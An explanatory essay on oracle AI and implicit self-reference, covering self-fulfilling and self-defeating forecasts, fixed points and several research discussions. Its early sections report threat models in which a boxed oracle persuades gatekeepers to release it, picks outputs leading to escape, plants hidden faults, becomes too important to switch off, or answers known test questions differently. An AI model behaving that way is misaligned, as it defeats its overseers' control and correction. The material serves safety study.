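# Implicit self-reference in ordinary forecasting questions put to an oracle AI

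## What an oracle AI is, and why its users might be told not to ask about it

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system meant to affect the world only by answering questions. Someone types in a question, the system returns a sentence or a number, and people decide what to do about it. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, his book *Superintelligence* describes the oracle as one of several "castes" of strong AI. The others are the genie, which carries out its owner's wishes, the sovereign, which acts on its own goals, and the tool, which is closer to ordinary software.

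One obvious precaution is to forbid users from asking an oracle AI about itself. This would rule out questions like "Will you answer no?", but it may miss more important questions that involve the oracle without mentioning it. For example, if enough traders ask the oracle "What will bitcoin cost at the end of the month?", the price will depend partly on what it tells them. How many such questions the ban misses depends on how strongly the oracle's existence and answers affect the things people want it to forecast.

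### Why build a system that only answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems free to act. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives two reasons. First, a confined system that controls no machinery cannot build a means of escape, so its main route to power is persuasion. Second, a safe oracle is easier to define than a safe AI that acts. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would give an acting AI different values and disagree about whether the result was safe, but they could all agree on an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. The companion paper estimates that a safe acting AI is many orders of magnitude harder to specify, but cautions against taking this too literally.

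An oracle can still be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in five conversations and persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of them, though the gatekeepers stood to gain $10 by refusing. Yudkowsky also doubts that a pure answering machine is possible. According to LessWrong's summary of his argument, picking true beliefs out of countless false ones is already a search with a goal, and more computers and other resources would help a system pursue that goal.

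Much of the early advice is about how to ask an oracle questions. The companion paper suggests limiting the oracle to a few permitted replies, such as "yes", "no" and "undetermined", to leave it little room for persuasion. It also suggests asking questions that people could solve for themselves given time, and checking a random sample after the oracle has answered. Choosing the test questions beforehand is a mistake, because the oracle may work out which ones they are and answer those differently. A dry policy question, such as what a 1% rise in income tax would do over ten years, looks safe to ask.

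Work on oracle AI continues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio works. It is developing a "Predictor" that assigns probabilities to statements and has no stake in the outcome. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast this with earlier oracle work, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences at all. They also want it to forecast the effects of its own published answers, which conflicts with any rule against asking an oracle about itself.

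### Reasons to forbid questions about the oracle

Paradox is the most familiar reason. Ask an oracle "Will you answer no?" and allow only yes or no. If it answers yes, it has predicted a no that never came. If it answers no, then it did answer no, and the denial is false. The same knot appears wherever one program can predict another. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives a very short version, a program that works out its own output and returns the opposite. (An "oracle" in that paper is a device of theoretical computer science, an imaginary component that answers questions about programs.)

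This paradox has a formal solution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a machine that asks such an oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability at least one half, then does the reverse of the reply. Any fixed reply makes itself false, but the oracle can avoid this by choosing its reply with a fair coin flip. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at exactly one half both replies count as correct. The paradox therefore denies the user a useful answer but does little other harm, so it is a rather weak reason for a ban.

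A weightier reason is that an oracle's answers can be self-fulfilling. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast would come true, and something other than the facts has to determine which one it gives. If the oracle is trained only for accuracy, it has an incentive to give whichever answer makes the world easiest to predict. Questions about its own future answers are the extreme case, because it can make any such forecast true by later giving the answer it predicted. The worry is sound, but a ban on questions about the oracle addresses only a small part of it, since questions like the stock market one don't mention the oracle.

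Another reason to forbid such questions is that an oracle might use its answers to get itself released. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the oracle values escape above every other result and at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to let it out. Such an oracle chooses that output. Its advice is least trustworthy when the question is about its own confinement or the design of its successor. When the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked a forum for suggestions in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one reply was "What could we do that would make it safer for us to operate you?" Forbidding these questions removes the oracle's most convenient way to influence its release. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, though, the escape output is available whatever the question, and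 the companion paper expects a hostile oracle to work just as well by offering brilliant technology with hidden faults, or by becoming so important to the economy that nobody dares switch it off.

### What the ban would say

Despite these motives, no published proposal appears to work out the ban in detail. Some people who replied to the institute's call instead wanted to ask the oracle about its own operation, such as how many watts or operations an answer would take. *First and last questions for GPT-5*, another forum list, includes a request for the system to describe itself, with the proviso "If very probably safe". The proviso shows caution about a self-directed question but falls well short of a rule against asking one.

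*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) would let public users query LawZero's system only in "fact mode", a register reserved in its training data for known information, and would not let them ask about the behaviour of agents. The rule is meant to prevent misuse, such as asking what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD. The rule would cover "What will you answer tomorrow?" only if the system is an agent, which the design aims to avoid. Taken literally, the rule would also stop users from asking who will win an election.

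For an oracle whose answers people read, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose answers stay the same whether or not anyone learns them. They also accept questions where the best answer remains the best after the oracle has given it. For example, if one share was going to outperform the others this week anyway, naming it may push its price up further, but it is still the right answer. Applying either test requires knowing how people will respond to the answer, which can't be determined from the question's wording.

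The ban in its most natural form goes by subject matter: nobody may ask the oracle about itself, its answers, its release or its successors, and the oracle refuses such a question if one arrives. (What counts as "the oracle", given copies and near-copies, is a problem of its own.)

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, has a related rule that is exact. *EFI Pairs Without One-Way Puzzles* (2026) defines an oracle, again in the formal sense, that reports the digits of the probability that a randomised program produces a given output. A program that could consult this oracle about itself could use the reply to make the reply false. Randomising the reply would not solve this, because the digits must be exact. Instead, every query has a rank and can concern only programs whose own queries have a strictly lower rank.

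That restriction removes the contradiction. It is broader than a ban on naming the oracle because it excludes questions about anything that consults the oracle at the same level or above. It works for programs because they depend on the oracle through definite calls, although the ranks of their queries are awkward to track when a program computes them as it runs. For an economy or an electorate, there is no record of such calls.

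### Dependence without mention

A question has *explicit self-reference* when it refers to the oracle or its answers, such as "What will you say tomorrow?" This is also called a self-directed question. A question has *implicit self-reference* when it doesn't mention the oracle but its true answer depends on the oracle. The bitcoin question is an example if traders follow the oracle.

The outcome can depend on the oracle's existence or on its answer. The *effect of presence* is the difference the oracle makes by existing and being in use, regardless of how it answers the question. For example, an investment fund that replaces its analysts with the oracle changes the bitcoin market before anyone asks the oracle about bitcoin. The *effect of the answer* is the difference the answer makes once somebody reads it, as when the oracle forecasts a fall in bitcoin's price and holders sell. If the oracle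 refused every question about bitcoin, it would remove only the effect of the answer, because the fund would still have replaced its analysts.

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum proposal for a system with no notion that it can affect the world, gives an example of an oracle's presence in the world it predicts. The system, which has read-only access to the internet, finds a cure for cancer, and the newspapers fill with stories about a famous oracle running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The oracle is then part of the data from which the system predicts, and later questions about medicine or the news concern a world in which people know about it.

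LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a prophecy self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true, and self-refuting (more usually *self-defeating*) if making it lowers that chance. A forecast that a bank will fail is self-fulfilling when depositors read it and withdraw their money, while a forecast of a traffic jam is self-defeating when drivers read it and take the train. A self-fulfilling forecast can still be inaccurate. If a bank has a 5% chance of failing and a forecast of 90% raises that chance to 40%, the forecast is far too high even though it made the failure much more likely.

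A *reaction function*, q(p), helps keep these apart. It gives the probability of an event after someone announces the forecast p. For the bank, q(0.9) = 0.4. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after someone announces it, so q(p) = p.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the underlying idea to debates among economists and sociologists from 1928 onwards. The paper gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. Her chance of success becomes 0.1 if the oracle announces 0.1, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9, because the higher forecast brings in money and effort. An announcement of 0.8 would also be accurate, but precariously so. Most other forecasts would be wrong once announced. In Heitzig's worked version, for example, announcing 0.4 leaves her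 with a chance of about 0.31. An oracle committed to honesty has no reason to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, since either would be accurate once announced.

Forecasting a quantity can also change it. Armstrong and O'Rourke invent companies whose profit, once the oracle's forecast is public, equals 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise make a profit of 6, a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. The correct forecast can't be worked out from the company's finances alone, because it has to account for its own effect on the profit. It is 10.5, since 70% of 6 is 4.2, 60% of 10.5 is 6.3, and the two add up to 10.5.

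### Eight test questions

With these terms, the income tax example looks less innocent. An oracle good enough to forecast ten years of an economy would probably spend those years advising employers on hiring, investors on what to buy and finance ministries on what to tax. What a 1% rise does to work and revenue depends on all of that, even if the answer to the tax question itself stays in a drawer. If the answer gets out, it has an effect too. A government that expects disappointing revenue may cut spending early, and high earners may bring income forward to beat the rise. Perhaps these effects are small. The wording of the question gives no clue either way, and the economy it asks about contains the oracle. (Philosophers and AI researchers discuss the general predicament, that of a reasoner who is part of the world it reasons about, under the name of embedded agency.)

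The following questions make a fair test of any rule about what an oracle may be asked:

1. When will the next solar eclipse begin over a given city?
2. How much rain will fall in a given city next month?
3. What will a 1% rise in income tax do over ten years?
4. What will bitcoin cost at the end of the month?
5. Who will win the 2028 US presidential election?
6. Will the US Congress pass an AI safety law by the end of 2027?
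7. Will anyone settle P versus NP by 2030? (This is the open problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.)
8. What will you answer tomorrow?

Forecasts don't affect the moon, and hardly any affect the rain. But people can read a forecast about bitcoin or an election and trade or vote on it. A law on AI safety might regulate the oracle itself, and the oracle's conduct in the meantime could persuade Congress to act. The oracle might also supply the proof that settles P versus NP. Yet of the eight questions, only "What will you answer tomorrow?" names the oracle, so the ban in its natural form would exclude only that one.

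## The argument that a forecaster inside the world must take account of itself

Implicit self-reference arises because a good forecast about society must allow for the effects of a widely used oracle. It doesn't follow that the oracle must recognise itself, although the two claims are easy to confuse.

### Forecasting from inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. He isn't in the game, so he can predict it without thinking about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to predict. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of that world, and because she is smaller than it, she can't hold a complete and detailed model of it in her head. The paper calls agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents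 like Emmy "embedded", and points out that the best current theories of rational agents mostly describe dualistic ones.

Much of their survey concerns how an embedded agent should choose its actions or build its successors, but only their remarks on maps are relevant to the argument about oracles. Mapping a territory that contains the map is not very hard if the territory "holds still". It gets harder when the map changes the territory, because then "different maps create different worlds". In their example, the builders of an unfinished road will look at the map and then build the road to prove it wrong, so no map of the finished road can be right. Few audiences are so determined to prove a forecast wrong, but any forecaster whose audience reacts to the forecast faces the mapmaker's problem to some degree.

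Alexei can ignore himself because the game he plays doesn't contain him, not because he acts on it through a narrow channel. An oracle AI looks more like Alexei than Emmy because it also takes in questions and gives out answers through one narrow channel. But the people who read its answers live in the world it is forecasting, and they may buy, vote or legislate differently as a result.

### Four steps and three conclusions

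The argument runs as follows:

1. The oracle is part of the world whose future it forecasts.
2. Its existence, its use and its answers are among the causes of social outcomes such as prices, election results and laws.
3. A reliably accurate forecast of an outcome reflects every cause that makes a material difference to it.
4. So where the oracle makes a material difference to an outcome, a reliably accurate forecast of that outcome reflects the oracle.

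Step 1 is hard to dispute for a physical machine with users. Step 2 is an empirical claim whose strength varies a great deal between questions. Step 3 includes the word "reliably" because a single forecast can be right by luck, or because two mistakes cancel out. In the same step, a forecast "reflects" a cause if it would have come out differently had the cause been different enough to change the outcome.

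That condition is weaker than it may sound. Sailors had usable tide tables long before anyone understood gravity. The compilers worked from records of past tides, which the moon's pull had shaped, so the tables reflected the moon's gravity even though the compilers had no concept of it.

Steps 1 and 2 alone imply that the oracle affects the outcome. This would be true even of an oracle that answered at random, provided people listened. With step 3, they also imply that a forecast must reflect that effect to be accurate. An actual oracle may ignore its own influence and get the answer wrong.

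The remaining conclusion is that the oracle must represent itself as itself, meaning that it has a model of the oracle and recognises that it is the oracle being modelled. None of the four steps supports this. The conclusion needs a further premise, that a forecast can reflect the oracle only if the oracle recognises itself, and the tide tables make that premise doubtful. The premise matters in practice because anyone who hopes to eliminate implicit self-reference by building an oracle with no self-knowledge is relying on it.

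### Influence too small to matter

One could resist the argument by denying that the oracle makes a material difference. Most forecasts don't change the outcome they predict. For example, a user who asks who will win an election and keeps the answer private has only one vote with which to affect the result.

Ignoring a small influence also barely worsens a forecaster's expected score. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a candidate would have a 60% chance of winning an election if the oracle didn't exist, and the oracle's influence raises that chance to 60.5%. The expected penalty for forecasting 60% is then only 0.000025 larger than for forecasting 60.5%. If the oracle's influence raises the chance to 70%, the extra penalty for forecasting 60% is 0.01, or 400 times as much.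 So step 3 is plausible only with the word "material" in it, and for many questions the objection succeeds.

An accurate oracle has less reason to assume that its forecasts won't affect the outcome, because people listen to forecasters with good records. Even a bad record may not remove that influence. In an experiment described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI's predictions still affected people's choices after failing five times in a row. Influence also matters more when the outcome is close, since moving 1% of voters can decide a tight race but not a landslide.

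Somebody also has to judge whether the influence is negligible, which means estimating how many people will read the answer and what they will do in response. The oracle's designers could make this estimate, so the oracle still wouldn't need to think about itself. But they would have to revise the estimate as the oracle's audience grew.

### What prices and polls already contain

Even a large influence from the oracle may already be in the data. If funds that follow the oracle hold a tenth of all bitcoin, their habits show up in the price history, and a forecaster who extrapolates from that history will allow for them without having heard of the oracle. Polls also capture the oracle's influence, because voters who took their opinions from it will report them to the pollster. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the risks of AI systems that only predict, notes that the training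 data for such a system probably includes material that earlier predictive models influenced. If one of those models was a close predecessor, the new system is learning from something similar to its own effects.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the oracle needs a model of itself, but it doesn't undermine step 4, because a forecast based on those prices reflects the oracle, just as the tide tables reflected the moon. The route works best for the effect of presence, especially when the oracle has been in use for some time and its influence is fairly steady.

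It works much less well for the effect of the answer. Today's price forms before the oracle answers, so traders can only guess the answer and trade on that guess. If they guess perfectly, they learn nothing new when the answer is published, and the price doesn't move. If the answer surprises them and the price moves, today's price can't have included that effect, however efficient the market is.

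The relevant record also ends when the oracle changes. If a hundred million people adopt a new version within a month, there is no earlier period in which that version had that much influence. Several of the test questions have hardly any relevant record; for example, nobody has ten years of data on an economy that relied on this oracle.

According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, training on historical data doesn't determine whether a system will take account of its own influence when it makes predictions. The system's predictions never influenced the records it learned from, so training didn't reward it for allowing for that influence. Training didn't reward it for ignoring its influence either, because the records contain no case in which its prediction should have influenced the world and failed to. Its behaviour on questions about the future therefore depends on how it generalises.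 It has read plenty of text in which people think about how others will react to a forecast, and it may reason in the same way. It might then start from a rough guess about what future predictors will say, follow the chain of predictions about predictions for only a few levels, or look for a prediction that would remain true after people had acted on it. Only tests on real models can show which of these happens.

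### A predictor with no concept of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes proposes building an oracle that doesn't represent itself as itself. A well-understood training program searches a vast space of possible world models for one that predicts its data well, for example 100,000 years of YouTube video. The resulting model may contain facts about supercomputers, including the one it runs on, but nothing connects those facts with its own calculations. Users don't address it as "you". To get a cure for cancer, they use ordinary software to extract the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, and try the treatment it describes.

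Byrnes thinks that to steer the world through its answers, a system must know both what it is doing, such as writing a 0 into a particular register, and what happens when people read the result. His design would keep the system from knowing what it is doing, without limiting what it learns about people's reactions.

If this works, the oracle doesn't have to represent itself as itself, but it would still affect the world. Byrnes expects that once it has read about the famous oracle in Mexico, it will model that oracle from the outside, as it would anything else in the news. It might even read its own source code. If users then ask for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it might produce a scenario in which the scientists in Mexico get the treatment from their oracle.

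This outside model would be imperfect, because a perfect one would have to simulate itself simulating itself without end. Byrnes sees no reason to expect the system's predictions about the oracle in Mexico to be correct. Errors in those predictions may not matter much for questions about medical research, but they could for questions about bitcoin, because a system that wrongly predicts what a famous oracle will tell traders will probably get the price wrong too.

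Several people who commented on the proposal doubted that anyone could build such a system. One pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a system trained to predict well may learn that it affects the world. This commenter thought that two of Byrnes's three examples could easily become self-aware. One was a descendant of the language model GPT-2, and the other was an algorithm resembling the human neocortex, which the commenter thought sounded like a human being. Byrnes then said he was no longer confident about the third example, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power.

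Another commenter suggested that a system would stay unaware of itself if no information about its effects ever reached it, but thought this close to impossible for a machine in the real world. The commenter had worked for an advertising data company that removed personal details from its records to the legal standard. The company later found it could still narrow each record down to about three people. Removing the traces of a popular oracle would presumably be harder, since they would include every price and opinion it had changed.

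A similar dispute followed when John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that self-unawareness is the normal state of machine learning. (The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary prediction machine from a parable by Abram Demski.) Maxwell wrote that a learning algorithm given data about itself will look for patterns there as it would in any other data. A commenter, evhub, replied that such a system would store the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of the Predict-O-Matic. The commenter argued that training favours simple models, and the simpler model would use the same machinery for both. Maxwell answered that you can assume two staplers work alike without thinking they are the same stapler, and neither persuaded the other.

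Lukas Finnveden's comment on the same post is more useful, because it explains how the answer depends on the way the system is trained. If developers train the system on a fixed set of past events, its predictions can't change those events, and nothing selects for models that consider their own influence. If instead the system publishes forecasts and then learns from what happens next, models that allow for their influence will make fewer errors, so training will select for them. Finnveden adds that developers might do this while thinking of it as ordinary training on data. Maxwell agreed that this kind of training was different and said he hadn't meant to defend it. A commercial oracle that keeps learning from the results of its published forecasts would be trained this way.

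Even under that sort of training, a system can make self-fulfilling forecasts without representing its own influence. Vanessa Kosoy gives a simple model of this in the same discussion. In each round, a predictor says either A or B. A happens 99% of the time when it says A, and B always happens when it says B. The predictor assumes that its predictions have no effect and that A has the same fixed chance in every round. It estimates that chance from past rounds, then says A with that probability and B otherwise.

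Suppose the predictor begins by saying B half the time. B then happens in all of those rounds and in 1% of the others, or 50.5% of the total. The predictor raises its estimate for B and says B slightly more often, which makes B happen slightly more often. In general, if it says B with frequency *f*, B happens with frequency *f* + 0.01(1 − *f*), which is greater than *f* until *f* reaches 1. In the long run the predictor says B every time and is right every time, even though it still wrongly assumes that its words make no difference.

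### A predictor that trusts predictors

Maxwell at first thought that a machine with no concept of itself wouldn't make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. He compared it with an influential stock analyst who believes that shares in Acme Corp are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing this, the analyst realises that investors will read it and sell, so the shares will no longer be overvalued. The analyst then looks for a different column that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argued that this search is an extra step, which nothing would lead a simple predictor to take.

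In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, he described how a predictor could end up taking it anyway. All it needs is to believe that some predictor is extremely accurate, and to make its forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising the story until the parts fit together. Call the machine making the forecast A and the predictor it trusts B. An important person is about to ask B a question and act on the reply. Then:

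1. A drafts a story in which B forecasts some result, X.
2. A works out how the person would react to that forecast, and finds that the result would be something else, X′.
3. In this draft B has made a false forecast, which doesn't fit its excellent record. A changes the story so that B forecasts X′.
4. The person in the story now reads X′ and reacts differently, which leads to yet another result, X″. A changes B's forecast again.
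5. The revisions stop at a fixed point, and A gives that as its own forecast.

A never needs to identify B. If B happens to be A, the person receives the forecast A settled on, acts on it and makes it come true. A has then produced a self-fulfilling forecast while reasoning only about what some reliable machine would predict.

The first draft can determine which forecast comes out. In Heitzig's startup example, if the oracle's first draft gives the founder a 40% chance of success, revisions lower it to 31%, 23%, 17% and on towards 10%. If the first draft is 85%, revisions raise it towards 90%. The oracle's arbitrary starting point would therefore strongly affect whether the business succeeds.

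According to Maxwell, a machine might represent itself only as a reliable predictor because a detailed self-model leads to an infinite regress, in which the simulated machine has to simulate a machine of its own. A practical design would cut off the regress and use a cruder model, such as that the machine's "predictions always seem to come true". That model is enough to start the revisions. A simulation that breaks down could also start them. If the innermost copy crashes, the copy above it predicts a world that has received no forecast. The next copy up predicts a world that has received that prediction, and each further layer adds another round of revision.

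When a reader asked for more detail, Maxwell conceded that the process wouldn't always work. Changing B's forecast to match the result might make the rest of the story less believable, and the process could stall. He still thought that a story in which the trusted forecast comes true would be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it. A could also search by elimination, keeping a million versions of the story, each with a different forecast from B, and discarding the ones in which B turns out to be wrong.

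Repeated questions could also lead an oracle to a fixed point without any such search. Suppose people keep asking it the same question, and each time its new data include its last answer and the public's reaction. Its answers may change until it reaches one that it keeps repeating. Two oracles with no self-knowledge could lead each other to a fixed point in the same way if each received the other's forecasts.

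Maxwell had offered a prize for a clear account of what could go wrong, and he gave it to a commenter called Bunthut. Bunthut imagined a predictor with a mistaken belief about "the metal box on your desk", which is the predictor itself. It believes the box always chooses whichever self-fulfilling forecast will lead to the most paperclips. Suppose you ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how much effort you put into protecting them, which depends on what the box tells you. The less secure the records are, the more you will rely on paper, and the more paperclips you will need. So the predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest probability that would come true once you heard it. It reports that probability, and the forecast is accurate. By forecasting honestly from a baseless belief about the box, the predictor has made that belief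 true.

These are thought experiments, and they assume a forecaster that revises its story for consistency or relies on a crude model of itself. They still refute the idea that an oracle must recognise itself before it can make self-fulfilling forecasts. They also count against self-unawareness as a safety measure. Byrnes's design might stop an oracle from plotting to change the world, but the oracle could still settle on a forecast because people's belief in that forecast would make it true.

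### What self-recognition would add

An oracle can account for the effects of its own answer, the cause that seems to require the most self-knowledge, without any part of it having to represent itself. Heitzig describes a system that does this by dividing the work. A network receives possible reports from outside and estimates what would happen after each one, and a separate search procedure uses these estimates to decide what to publish. The network doesn't have to model the process that produces the reports or identify them as its own.

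Self-recognition can still improve forecasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. If other agents resemble them, for instance because developers built them all from the same base model, an agent's own inclinations are evidence about what the others will do. In such cases, these agents predict better on average than agents that treat themselves as separate from the world.

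Recognising its own copies could help an oracle forecast the price of bitcoin. If ten million traders are consulting copies of the same oracle, a copy that recognises the others can treat its own provisional answer as a sample of what they are telling their users. An oracle without self-recognition would have to infer this from their past answers, which might be out of date. Self-recognition can therefore improve accuracy, and there is commercial pressure to pursue that improvement, but an oracle could still forecast fairly well without it.

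### How much is inevitable

The argument shows only that if an oracle materially affects an outcome, nobody can forecast that outcome reliably while ignoring the oracle's influence. This also applies to human forecasters and rival machines. The oracle has a particular difficulty because its influence includes the effect of an answer it hasn't yet given.

The condition fails for the solar eclipse and, for all practical purposes, for next month's rain. "What will you answer tomorrow?" is at the other extreme, since the oracle's answer is the outcome. Even that question doesn't require self-recognition, because software could replace "you" with a description of the machine. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* similarly suggests holding up a giant mirror and asking how scientists might make "this type of system" better.

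The price of bitcoin meets the condition if enough people with enough money follow the oracle. If its answer stays sealed until the end of the month, only the oracle's presence can affect the price, and the price may already reflect much of that effect. The presidential election meets the condition most clearly when the race is close and many voters have read the forecast. The oracle's presence might matter less, since both campaigns can use it and some of the effects may cancel. The income tax question probably meets the condition too, but a ten-year forecast is uncertain for many other reasons, and the error from leaving the oracle out might be small by comparison.

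Questions about an AI safety law or a solution to P versus NP are different because AI is part of the subject. A forecaster who ignored what AI systems can do or have recently done would leave out some of the main causes. How much this particular oracle matters to the forecast depends on how it compares with other systems. If several companies have systems of similar ability, another system might find the proof or cause the scandal that leads Congress to act, so removing this oracle from the world would change the probabilities very little. If it is well ahead of the others, the forecast depends heavily on what it can do and what people ask it to do.

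## The mathematics of forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists were arguing about forecasts that alter their own subject decades before anyone proposed an oracle AI. In the 1920s, many hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that this was hopeless. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), his reason was that a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and so changes the outcome. He thought this separated forecasts about society from forecasts about nature, and that economic theory and statistics alone couldn't solve this problem.

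The philosopher Karl Popper later called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". Oedipus's parents abandoned him because of a prophecy, and this made it come true. Heitzig lists Popper's effect alongside Morgenstern's argument as a claim that correct public prediction is impossible.

If a forecast changes the outcome, a forecaster who ignores the change will usually be wrong. But the forecaster could look for a forecast that will be correct once people have reacted to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani explored this possibility for prices. They distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction will still come true. Herbert Simon explored the same possibility for elections that year.

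Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast can move voters towards the candidate it favours (a bandwagon effect) or towards the other one (an underdog effect). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate would get 54% of the vote if the published forecast were a tie. The underdog effect takes 1.5 points from her for each point the forecast puts her above 50%, and adds 1.5 for each point below. If a pollster publishes 54%, she loses 6 points and gets 48%, which loses her the election. If the pollster publishes 51.6%, she loses only 2.4 points and gets 51.6%, as forecast.

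### Why a correct forecast exists

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one forecast is correct once announced whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning without jumps. For the probability of a single event, a drawing is enough to prove this. The horizontal axis of a square shows the announced probability p, and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability q(p), called the reaction function. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal, because q(p) = p there.

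1. At the left edge the forecast is 0. The resulting probability can't be less than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal.
2. At the right edge the forecast is 1. The resulting probability can't be more than 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal.
3. A pencil that stays on the paper and inside the square can't get from one edge to the other without touching the diagonal.

The difference q(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts over several outcomes.

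So a question can have a correct answer even when the answer given affects the outcome. This refutes the claim that public prediction is impossible in principle, provided the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. A vote share never does so strictly, because votes come in whole numbers, but if no jump is larger than a tenth of a percentage point, some forecast will be correct to within a tenth of a point.

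Large jumps cause more serious problems, and so do forecasts that draw on a lot of data. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) revisited Grunberg and Modigliani's problem using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result is therefore a weaker guide to real markets than it seems.

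### A bank and a water shortage

Suppose that the probability of a bank failing within a year is

q(p) = 0.04 + 0.6p

once an oracle has announced p. If the oracle announces 0%, the risk is 4%. Each extra point in the forecast frightens enough depositors to add 0.6 points. An oracle that treats 4% as a plain fact about the bank and announces it will raise the risk to 6.4%, and its forecast will be too low. To be correct, p must equal 0.04 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.04 / 0.4, or 10%.

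The correct forecast is two and a half times the risk the bank would face after a forecast of zero, so most of the 10% comes from the announcement. An accurate oracle could therefore do serious damage without being dishonest, and a depositor who checked its record would find nothing wrong.

Self-defeating forecasts can be correct too. Suppose that a city's chance of running short of water in August is

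q(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

because households save water when they expect a shortage. Announcing 90% cuts the chance to 18%, which makes the forecast look foolish although it did a lot of good. Announcing 18% raises the chance to 75.6%. The only correct forecast is 50%, since 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

### When no forecast is correct

Now suppose that a regulator will rescue the bank if the oracle puts its risk of failure at 50% or more, and that the bank will fail without a rescue. Any forecast below 50% leads to failure, so the right figure would have been 100%. Any forecast of 50% or more leads to a rescue, so the right figure would have been 0%. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no probability the oracle could give is correct.

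The question about this bank has the same reaction function as "Will your answer to this question be below 50%?" A ban on questions about the oracle would exclude the second question but allow the one about the bank, though the oracle faces the same difficulty in both. Questions about the oracle's own answer are also not always paradoxical. If the question said "above" instead of "below", it would have two correct answers, 0% and 100%.

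Thresholds of this kind are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of doctors who treat patients once a predicted risk passes a fixed level, which abruptly lowers the chance of illness. A single regulator with a published rule produces one big jump, while many people with different thresholds produce small jumps that partly smooth out into a slope.

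An oracle can get round the jump, in a limited sense, by randomising. Suppose it tosses a fair coin and announces either 49.9% or 50.1%. Banks fail after the lower figure and survive after the higher one. Over many such cases about half the banks fail, which matches forecasts of about 50%, so the forecasts look well calibrated. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can reach this sort of calibration to any chosen precision, whatever the reaction function is. The forecaster doesn't need to know the function beforehand and can learn from the results of its forecasts.

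The word "about" matters because Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. An auditor who separated the 49.9% forecasts from the 50.1% forecasts would find that every bank in one group failed and every bank in the other survived. The guarantee answers Morgenstern as far as long-run statistics go, but it's not much use to a depositor who asks once about one bank.

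### When several forecasts are correct

A curve can also meet the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. The chance of a run is then

q(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The part after the minus sign is zero when any of its brackets is zero, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. Depositors in this example react more strongly to a change in a middling forecast than to a change in one near 10% or 90%, so the curve is a shallow S.

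A continuous curve can cross the diagonal several times only if it is steeper than the diagonal somewhere, which means that over some range, raising the forecast by one point raises the probability by more than one point. If the slope always stays below 1, as for the bank with a slope of 0.6, only one forecast is correct.

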